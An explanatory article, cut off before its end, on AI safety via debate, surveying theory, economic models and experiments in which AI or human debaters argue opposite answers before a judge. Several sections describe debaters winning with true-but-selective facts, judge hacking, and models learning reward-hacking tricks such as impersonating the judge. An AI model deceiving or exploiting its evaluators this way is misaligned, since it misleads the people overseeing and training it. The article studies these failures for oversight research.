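# Two AI agents arguing opposite sides to a human judge: does it help people decide?

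## What two opposing AI agents are meant to do for a human judge

In AI debate, two AI agents argue for conflicting answers to the same question, and a judge, usually a person, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Researchers have since also tried using it to help people directly with hard questions.

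In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, for example, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents a detective story called *The Diamond Necklace*. A hostess leaves her necklace on her bed before a dinner party and finds it gone after the guests have left. One agent had to accuse a guest named Fiona Duncan, and the other had to accuse Colonel Barrow. Duncan had brought a purse big enough for the necklace, and her pointed heels could have left the dents in the bedroom carpet. Barrow had gone to the restroom, where he could plainly see the bed, and wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Each accusation can also be answered. Duncan and Barrow both visited the restroom, so opportunity does not single her out. The hostess had hung Barrow's coat in the closet when he arrived, so he could not reach its pockets during drinks.

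A person who had never read the story then had to pick the thief. In the story's solution, the thief is Duncan, but the case is not easy even with all the evidence. On the website that published the mystery, 1,040 readers marked her as guilty and 913 marked Barrow.

The researchers assign each of the two agents, called debaters, a side by choosing which suspect it accuses, so one of them always argues for something false. The debaters alternate, taking six turns in total in this case. Each first sets out facts that favour its side without accusing anyone, then makes its accusation, then answers the other debater. They are told not to invent facts, but they may choose which true facts to stress and how to interpret them. A human judge reads the exchange and chooses a suspect, and this choice is the verdict.

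Irving and colleagues described a slightly different game, in which the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Each tries only to win, and one debater's win is the other's loss. For experiments, Irving and colleagues recommended assigning one debater to be honest and the other to lie, because debaters who were free to choose might both tell the truth, and the experiment wouldn't show whether a lie could have won.

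### The problem with a single explanation

Most people who consult AI hear from one system, which gives an answer and some reasons for it. Those reasons can be persuasive whether or not the answer is right. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a fluent rationale can make people more likely to accept a recommendation while leaving out factors that influenced it, and that people may rely on errors that a system states with confidence. Accepting a wrong answer in this way is called over-reliance, and a selection of true facts can be enough to cause it. An adviser could mention Barrow's large pockets and leave out the closet without lying, and a person who had not read the story would have no reason to ask about the coat.

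People often can't check the answer either, for several reasons that Irving and Askell (2019) give in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The person may lack the knowledge. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowing both medicine and law. The problem may also take more reasoning than anyone can do in the time available, or the person's own biases may get in the way. They add that a system can mislead people without intending to. If it was trained only on human ratings, it may have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate highly.

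As opponents, the two agents have a motive to find flaws in each other's answers. The judge is then supposed to weigh those flaws rather than having to find them. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought of the passport, but can follow the objection and the reply once the agents raise them.

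### Helping a person decide, and training an AI system

People want verdicts from these debates for two separate purposes, and a setup that is good enough for one may fail at the other.

One purpose is to help somebody make a decision now. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) favours systems that lay out contestable arguments over systems that hand down a recommendation, and points to an earlier framework that gives users the evidence for and against a decision. In its medical example, a system recommends a drug because the symptoms fit a condition and the drug treats it. A physician who knows of a contraindication can dispute the second step, which may change the conclusion. The paper also warns that presenting arguments as stronger than they are causes over-reliance, while presenting them as weaker causes needless scepticism. Using two opposing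 debaters would be a departure from normal practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the person is usually deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That resembles consultancy, the usual comparison in debate experiments, in which a single agent argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

The other purpose is to produce a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, people compare a model's responses and say which they prefer. Developers use these preferences to build a second model that predicts what people will like, then train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. The language model learns to do whatever the raters reward, including being long-winded, flattering or falsely confident if that wins them over.

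Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems on work that their human supervisors cannot evaluate unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as designing training in which AI systems help people supervise those same systems accurately. Debate is one proposal, in which the debater that wins the verdict receives the reward. Under the original plan, the system need not debate after training. It can just answer the question, having learned which answers survive an opponent. Because people's time is expensive, a model that predicts their verdicts would judge most of the training debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also distinguishes debate used for training from debate held afterward, and evaluates it mainly as a method of labelling rewards.

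The distinction matters most when the judge is wrong. A person who picks the wrong suspect or the wrong drug has made one bad decision, and may still be able to look something up or ask a colleague before acting on it. In training, a debater that learns to provoke an error judges regularly make will be rewarded for it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

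### Measuring whether a verdict is any good

Both purposes require impartial judgement, meaning that the verdict does not depend on the judge's prior belief, the speaking order or either side's style. Duncan's accuser should fare no better for speaking first or for describing the carpet in forensic terms. Experimenters cannot observe impartiality directly, so they use four measures, each of which detects something the others miss.

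Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. To measure it, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, so this research often uses detective stories and obscure scientific facts. Accuracy after the debate means little unless it was also measured before, because some judges would have been right anyway. Carro and colleagues therefore ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating, show the debate, and then ask again.

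Harmful reversals are cases in which the judge was right before the exchange and wrong after it. Accuracy conceals them, because the change in accuracy is a net figure:

accuracy after − accuracy before = share moved from wrong to right − share moved from right to wrong

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among judges with mainstream views about COVID-19, accuracy on factual claims about the disease rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate. Judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 15.5% of sessions and from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6%, for a net gain of 6.9 points. The rate of harmful reversals also depends on the denominator. If 60 of 100 judges start out right and 6 of them end up wrong, the rate is 6% of all judges but 10% of those who started out right.

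Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Rahman and colleagues use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the judge's confidence, expressed as a probability, and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A verdict given with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. The score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a difference between two groups of judges may come from either.

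People use their confidence to decide when to stop checking, but how reliable it is seems to vary. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, human judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges in the same pool. Liu and colleagues' most confident judges, by contrast, were right less than half the time.

Side shift is the change in the share of judges choosing a side when only that side's presentation changes. It detects persuasive tactics, which are ways of presenting a case that raise its appeal without adding evidence. Accuracy can miss such tactics, as the invented figures below show. Three groups of 100 people judge the same dispute on the same evidence.

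| Which side uses the tactic | Judges choosing the true side | Judges choosing the false side | Accuracy | Side shift towards the user of the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 | 60% | – |
| The true side | 70 | 30 | 70% | +10 points |
| The false side | 50 | 50 | 50% | +10 points |
| Average of the two groups with a tactic | 60 | 40 | 60% | +10 points |

In this example, the tactic changed the decisions of ten judges in every hundred, and in one of the groups it moved them to the wrong answer. An experimenter who looked only at average accuracy would miss this and might conclude that the tactic was harmless, because the average is 60% with or without it. The average stays level only because the experimenter gave the tactic to the true side as often as to the false one, and nobody guarantees that balance outside an experiment. The tactic is also a problem for training, because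 a debater wins ten percentage points more often by using it, whichever side it argues, so a process that rewards winning would teach it to both sides.

### Two expectations about what opposition does

Supporters of debate expect opposition to expose such tactics. They rely on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a false account has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, and a single fact that does not fit is enough to refute it. Opposition should also expose padding and jargon, since a rival gains by pointing them out. Irving and Askell say a debater can also warn the judge about the judge's own biases. On this view, even a biased judge can do well if they are willing to adjust once the bias is revealed. If both debaters know this, their best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

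The rival expectation is that the verdict goes to whichever agent persuades better. Liu and colleagues stress that refuting a lie doesn't help if the judge does not recognise the refutation. Irving and colleagues themselves warned in 2018 that people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debater that opens with a falsehood the judge already believes may be impossible to beat. Irving and Askell go further, arguing that with a judge who welcomes misleading evidence and resists correction, the best-playing debater "might be quite malicious". On this view, two skilled persuaders would give the judge more rhetoric to resist than one adviser does, along with the impression of having heard both sides.

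Side shift is a better test than average accuracy of whether opponents expose each other's tactics or debate rewards performance, because judges could be fairly accurate on average in either case. If opponents expose tactics, side shift should fall towards zero once the other side has had a chance to reply. If debate rewards performance, side shift should stay positive whether the tactic supports the true answer or the false one, and better speakers should keep persuading judges to abandon right answers they began with.

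Both expectations could also be correct, for different judges. Irving and Askell suggest, only as an intuition, that debate makes strong judges better and weak judges worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere between them. The range of middling judges might be very wide, or the threshold might differ so much between questions that someone who can reliably judge a debate about a stolen necklace can't reliably judge one about a drug interaction.

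## Deciding whether opposition should be expected to favour the truth

Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the question, the debaters and the judge, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show which is harder in a particular setting. They expect lying to be harder fairly often, because an opponent can narrow a long argument down to one disputed point. A judge may be able to check that point even when they can't check the whole argument.

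### How one disputed point can settle a long argument

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can tell whether any one number is prime but has no time to test them all, so the rules require Alice to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The judge checks that her two figures add up to seven. If they do, at least one must be wrong, because the total is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong half, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

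| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the error in another part of the range, but Bob would have traced it there. Four divisions were enough to reach a single number, and a range of about a million would take only twenty. If Alice had given the right total and divided it truthfully, Bob would have had no false half to point to, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

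Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With an opponent, Alice wins a question q only if she can say something, x, that convinces H whatever Bob replies, y:

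there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a perfectly played debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Without an opponent, H could only check answers that come with a short proof. The authors call this an analogy because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that H never misjudges the last step.

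They also ran a small experiment with an AI judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing real pixels from the image. On six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. After a debate, it was right 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer during the debate, and 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit at the start. The last figure slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge then had to choose between two digits instead of ten. But the prime-counting argument also depends on commitment, since Alice could avoid being caught if she could revise her total. Anyone running a debate therefore has good reason to make both sides state their answers first and to hold them to what they say.

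### What the claim assumes about the judge

People are not H, and the argument applies to them only if they can do what H does. Irving and colleagues discuss several things that a judge would have to do:

- Settle the final point correctly, even if it contains unfamiliar terms. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge might have to check one inference about mathematical objects they have never heard of.
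- Give up a belief when a debater refutes it.
- Rule against a debater who loses on one point, even if that debater's other points still seem convincing. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving points unanswered, so judges may need explicit instructions.
- Reach a stable opinion. If every new statement still swings the judge at the end, the debate is not working. The organiser can find out by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.
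- Reward a debater who admits that the question can't be answered and defends that admission successfully. Otherwise debaters have to bluff on questions that are too hard for them.

Ruling on a single point works better for a proof than for most practical decisions. A doctor may suspect a disease because of five weak signs, and explaining one of them away should lower the doctor's confidence without reversing the diagnosis. The authors suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated it. Alternatively, one debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces of evidence combine in a way as simple as addition, but the authors are unsure about other cases.

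### Interested parties who can hide facts but not forge them

Economists had studied a similar problem decades earlier. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider people who try to influence a decision maker by providing verifiable information, which they can withhold but not fake.

A well-informed decision maker may not need competition. Take a buyer who knows that a used car has a service record and that the seller wants a high price. If the seller won't show the record, the buyer can assume it is bad. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have shown and what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to make up for a lack of this knowledge, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a more exact condition, which is that whatever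 the truth is, somebody must want it known.

In the necklace mystery, Barrow's accuser would rather not mention the closet, but mentioning it helps Duncan's accuser, so the judge hears about it without having to ask.

However, the result also requires that at least one side has the relevant fact, that the judge can tell it is genuine, and that one side gains by revealing it. The second condition fails if an AI debater invents a quotation and nobody checks it. The third fails when both answers are wrong. If another guest had taken the necklace, neither accuser would gain by saying so, and the judge would hear arguments only about two innocent people.

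Later models relax some of these assumptions, with mixed results. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* assumes that the parties already have the facts, but in practice they may have to look for them. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* finds that a decision maker may then prefer one biased expert to several, even if some of the others are biased the opposite way. This may also apply to debates in which the agents choose how hard to search. In *Dueling Experts Evidence Production and Imperfect Verification*, experts can fabricate evidence and the judge can mistake good evidence for bad. Each expert presents good evidence if it supports their side and fabricates evidence if it does not. The experts therefore always contradict each other, so the judge learns nothing from their disagreement. The judge always receives whatever good evidence exists, but may fail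 to recognise it.

### When the judge runs out of time

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a judge who reasons perfectly but can take in only a limited number of facts. In their model, which they call feature debate, a list of features describes the world. The debaters take turns revealing the true value of one feature, and each gets N turns. The judge knows in advance how likely each value is, updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate between 0 and 1. If the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater receives

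|estimate − a₂| − |estimate − a₁|

and the second receives the negative of this. Each debater therefore gains by being closer than the other to what the judge finally believes.

Suppose that a bridge is safe only if all three of its cables are sound. Each cable independently has a 1/2 chance of being sound, so the judge starts out believing there is a 1/8 chance that the bridge is safe. In fact, all three cables are sound. One debater says the bridge is safe and reveals a sound cable on each turn. The other says it is unsafe but has no damaged cable to reveal, so it talks about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the paint.

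| Turns for each debater | Judge's final belief that the bridge is safe | Payoff to the truthful side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With three turns, the side arguing for the true answer wins whatever the other side does. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that feature debate favours the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that matter to the answer. With one turn, the false side wins without making a false statement, because it can cast doubt on the bridge's safety without any facts, while its opponent needs three to show that the bridge is safe. If the debaters could choose their answers in that one-turn debate, both would do best to say 1/4, which is what the judge will end up believing.

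On other questions, the judge's confidence swings back and forth. Suppose an alarm sounds when an odd number of its three switches are on. Each switch has a 10% chance of being on, and all three are, so the alarm is sounding. The judge starts out 24% confident that it is. Learning that one switch is on raises this to 82%, learning about the second lowers it to 10%, and learning about the third raises it to 100%. If each debater has only one turn, whoever has the last turn wins. The judge ends at 24% if the debater arguing for the alarm goes first, and at 82% if that debater goes last.

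Kovařík and Carey turn this into a practical test. If reversing the speaking order changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. The test is useful because the organiser can run it without knowing the right answer. It doesn't catch every failure, though. In the one-turn debate about the bridge, for example, the judge ends at 1/4 whichever side speaks first.

Debate works better on ordinary lists of pros and cons, provided that each item is independent evidence. The strengths of the items then add up (on a logarithmic scale of odds), the speaking order doesn't matter, and each debater does best to use its strongest items. The judge can still be wrong because neither side had time to present all its evidence. Suppose the odds start even. One side has two facts that each multiply the odds in its favour by four, and the other has six that each halve them. Together,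 the eight facts give odds of 16 to 64, or a 20% chance that the first side is right. If each side has time to present only two facts, the judge arrives at odds of 16 to 4 and believes the first side with 80% confidence. A short debate can thus favour a side with a few strong facts over one with many weaker ones.

Debaters can also deliberately waste the judge's time. In one of Kovařík and Carey's constructions, a debater raises an alarming problem that the opponent can fully explain, but only over several turns. If the debater does this often enough, the judge has no time left to correct the first impression.

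### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half is wrong. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when he doesn't. Alice supports a false conclusion with a long series of plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither Bob nor the judge can find it, and Alice may not know where it is either.

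Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% likely to be right. Bob can fairly object that, if errors are independent, the chance of all 100 being right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But he could say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. If the judge rejects every long argument for this reason, many true conclusions will be rejected, but requiring Bob to name the faulty step will let Alice win with false ones.

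Giving both debaters the same abilities doesn't ensure that the honest one wins, because it can be much easier to build a flawed argument than to find what is wrong with it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, where a suitable protocol exists for a class of questions, the debater with the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even with limited computing time. This doesn't cover questions for which the honest side would need far more time than it has.

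*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives Bob an easier job, in which he needs to know roughly as much as Alice instead of more than her. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one and doesn't have to identify the false one. Alice then picks an estimate she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice knows no better than Bob where the flaw is, she can't reliably show that his estimates are wrong.

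This works only if the problem breaks down into parts, those parts into smaller parts, and so on. The paper focuses particularly on problems in which an AI system could answer any part correctly if asked, and so in some sense knows the answer. The conclusion must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change it much. The chain of 100 steps is not stable. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9% instead of 99%, the probability of the whole argument rises from 37% to 90%, and it would be hard to tell which estimate was better.

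*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* measures the fragility of such arguments by their fractional block sensitivity, which is roughly the number of separate ways in which wrong answers to the parts could overturn the conclusion. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, the sensitivity is ten. If all ten are true but any one would be enough, the sensitivity is one. When the protocol allows a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, it catches a wrong answer with probability ρ⁻ᵈ. For an argument with ten necessary steps that each rest on ten smaller necessary steps, that probability is 10⁻², or 1 in 100, which is no better than picking one of the 100 small steps at random. Catching errors in such arguments reliably takes much more computation. An organiser who can choose should therefore ask debaters for several independent reasons rather than one long chain.

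### Errors that a debater can look for

The judge can get the final point wrong even when an opponent finds the flaw. Geoffrey Irving (2025) and *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. Random mistakes are much less dangerous. If a judge gets 20% of final points wrong through lapses of attention, the majority of nine independent verdicts will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

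Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't average out systematic mistakes. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 1% of possible final points, but is wrong about them every time, perhaps because they involve a statistic that people usually misread. Debaters influence which point the argument ends on, and a debater with 100 independent lines of argument to choose from has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one ends on a point the judge gets wrong. The real risk may be smaller because an opponent can try to steer the argument elsewhere. But a debater gets many thousands of attempts in training, which gives judge hacking many chances to develop.

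The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits offers a hint of this. On random pixels, the AI judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. In debate, the liar's successes clustered on two digits, with 5s particularly easy to pass off as 8s and 4s as 9s. A judge's average error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do against a debater that has learned its weaknesses.

An opponent seems to help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI judge supplied the training reward. With no opponent, the model learned tricks such as impersonation and comments like "The judge is convinced". The researchers also tested a weaker judge while letting the first debater rebut its opponent's reply. Accuracy came close to that of the stronger judge without the rebuttal, but in both setups the verdicts became less reliable at a similar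 rate as training went on.

### What happened when people argued the two sides

Researchers have tested parts of the courtroom practice of having lawyers argue opposite sides in laboratory experiments. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) asked whether the practice counteracts bias. According to Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), they wrote 50 short factual statements about a tavern brawl in which a man had used force against an attacker. Half suggested that he had acted in lawful self-defence, and half that he had not. College students served as judges, and the researchers led half of them to expect that the man was guilty. Some panels heard a prosecutor and a defender read 25 statements each. Others heard one person read all 50, still sorted into the same two groups.

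Among students who had been led to expect guilt, significantly more reached a guilty verdict after hearing one speaker than after hearing two. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the statements against the defendant. The number of speakers made no significant difference among the other students.

This is encouraging for debate, because the facts were the same and only the opposition differed. But Damaska points out a serious limitation, which is that nobody had established whether the defendant was guilty, so the students who resisted their bias may have been the ones who got it wrong. The students also had no reason to doubt any of the 50 statements, so the experiment tested whether two speakers help biased people weigh agreed facts, not whether they help anyone detect a lie.

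In *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), 324 university students chose between two answers to problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They had 60 seconds for each problem, gaining 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Before they chose, two other participants who had seen the correct answer each recommended an answer. One of these "experts" earned 50 cents for every person who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every person who answered incorrectly. Everyone knew about this arrangement, but not which expert was which.

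Competition by itself helped mainly when both experts happened to recommend the correct answer. On the other problems, it improved results by an estimated 14 percentage points over people who worked alone, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The researchers then added fines for lying, a chance that they would replace false statements with true ones (verification), or an exchange of up to three reasons from each expert.

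| Added to the competition | Change in the chance that an expert told the truth, compared with competition alone | Change in the chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| $15 fine for lying | +44 points | +56 points |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 points | +51 points |
| 50% chance of verification | +5 points (not significant) | +23 points |
| 50% chance of verification, with a $1 fine if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
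| Exchange of reasons, free of charge | −11 points (not significant) | +44 points |

The $1 fine worked almost as well as the $15 one, although an expert could earn $5.50 by misleading a typical group of 11 people. But the researchers knew every answer and could punish every lie. Someone running a debate on an open question can punish only detected lies, so the conditions with a 50% chance of verification are closer to real use. In those conditions, checking worked much better when it came with a fine.

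The exchange of reasons is the condition closest to AI debate. One expert always told the truth and the other always lied, so participants never heard the two agree, yet they still did far better than people working alone. The study did not compare this with hearing from a single expert, so the result doesn't show that two opposing experts are better than one honest adviser.

Human advocates are also an imperfect guide to AI debaters. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts lawyers' view of the evidence to fit their side. A lawyer may sincerely miss the weakness in a case, whereas the lying experts in the SAT experiment knew the right answer.

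Results with scientific testimony are less favourable. *Expert Evidence*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera's summary of her research, reports that cross-examination does not seem to help jurors notice flawed methods. When a second expert pointed out the flaws, jurors became more sceptical of expert evidence in general, but no better at telling good research from bad. They seem to have taken the disagreement as a sign that experts say what they are paid to say or that the science is unsettled.

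A likely explanation for the difference is that people can check a reason for an SAT answer themselves, often within the minute they had, while judging a research method takes training. A second analysis of the SAT experiments, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), fits this explanation. It found that hearing the experts' reasons brought participants with low maths scores up to the level of those with high scores, but people still did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones.

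## Setting up the exchange when the judge cannot see the evidence

Many judges, unlike the students in the SAT experiments, can't check a debater's reasons themselves because the debaters have read something the judges haven't, such as a long case file. This information gap makes the judges depend on the debaters for facts as well as arguments.

In most of the early experiments, researchers deliberately limited the evidence the judge could see. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. For each question, they kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one, let the debaters read the story, and restricted the judge's access to it. Judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew, because the stories were fiction.

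*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about what an alien ship in one story mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. Elsewhere in the story the ship explains, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." That line is strong evidence against the bounty hunter answer, but a judge who can't read the story will see it only if a debater quotes it.

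### What each rule should prevent

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tried several sets of rules in pilot debates for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and explain why they kept the ones they did.

The researchers assigned the sides so that exactly one debater defended the right answer. Assigning sides suits experiments better than practice. A person with a real question may not know which two answers to assign, and an AI system that has to defend an answer it rates as wrong will produce misleading arguments it might not otherwise have made. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a compromise called open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it.

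Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Otherwise, the debater who went first could frame the question to suit their own side, and a dishonest debater who went second could build a story around what the honest one had said. After the openings, the debaters took turns, which made the argument easier to follow. The website showed the judge each round only when both speeches were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the judge might have guessed from the delay who was lying.

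The number of rounds was open. If debaters know which speech is the last, they can save a false claim for it, when nobody can reply. But a debate without any limit could go on until the debaters had quoted the whole story. The judge therefore decided when to stop, and lost a little for every extra round:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

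A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 90% scores −0.15 before the penalty, and one who gives it 10% scores −3.32. Judges get the best average score under this rule by reporting what they believe. Their pay didn't depend on the score, but the researchers ranked them by it.

Judges could also comment and ask questions after each round. In pilots without this rule, basic misunderstandings went uncorrected and debaters kept returning to points they had already settled. Honest debaters also tended to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

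Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Length limits keep a debater from winning just by writing more, and here they also kept most of the story hidden from the judge. In the pilots, debaters didn't always use the extra space when the limit was higher, and a lower limit sometimes left no room for a complete argument.

Finally, the website highlighted quotations that matched the story word for word. Without this check, a debater could invent a line, or an entire rival plot, and the judge could not find out. The check shows only that the words are in the story, so both sides could quote the line about the displeased masters and have it highlighted.

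### Short arguments alongside a readable text

The first experiments with these questions used simpler rules and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers defended assigned answers in at most 500 characters and chose up to three short passages as evidence. They wrote independently, so neither side answered the other. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story during that time.

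The workers did better when they saw the chosen passages, but adding the arguments had no clear effect. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these questions, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages and 71.7% with both passages and arguments. Of 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them.

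One possible reason was that neither side could reply, so Parrish and colleagues added a counter-argument to each side in their two-turn experiment. They also gave judges five minutes per verdict and kept only the better half of the 32 judges. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the passages, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not significant. When the researchers raised the reward for abstaining, judges answered wrongly 13% to 14% of the time, with or without the arguments.

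### Human debaters and a hidden text

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, except for what the debaters quoted. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debating team and six of the researchers. For comparison, judges also took part in consultancies with a human consultant, who was allowed twice the usual length.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, although consultants quoted more per round. Dishonest consultants, who could quote freely while leaving out the passage that would have exposed them, fooled the judge 40% of the time.

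The advantage of debate was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was imperfect because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed. The difference remained when they adjusted for who was judging. Judges also began with almost no opinion. Their starting probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so the result is weak evidence about judges who already hold a view, whom Rahman and colleagues tested later.

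When GPT-4, a leading model at the time, replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used evidence badly, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. This finding applied to one model in 2023 and held for only a few months.

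### AI debaters and human judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each speech. Another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the version it rated most persuasive. Debates ran for three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time, with a limit of 150 words per speech. Consultants had 300 words, so judges read about the same amount in both formats. A program marked every quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

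The researchers trained 30 people and kept 21 of them as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. On a different set of questions, where they saw only the question and the two answers, they were right 60% of the time.

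| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge could read | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Right without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Whole story, for five minutes | 72.2% | – | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 88% | 78% | 60% |

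The questions and judges differed between experiments, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than those between rows. Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time.

### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Both teams read the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A session could have several causes, so the columns below do not add up to 100%. The figures for Michael and colleagues cover only human debaters and consultants, and their debate column is based on about two dozen wrong verdicts.

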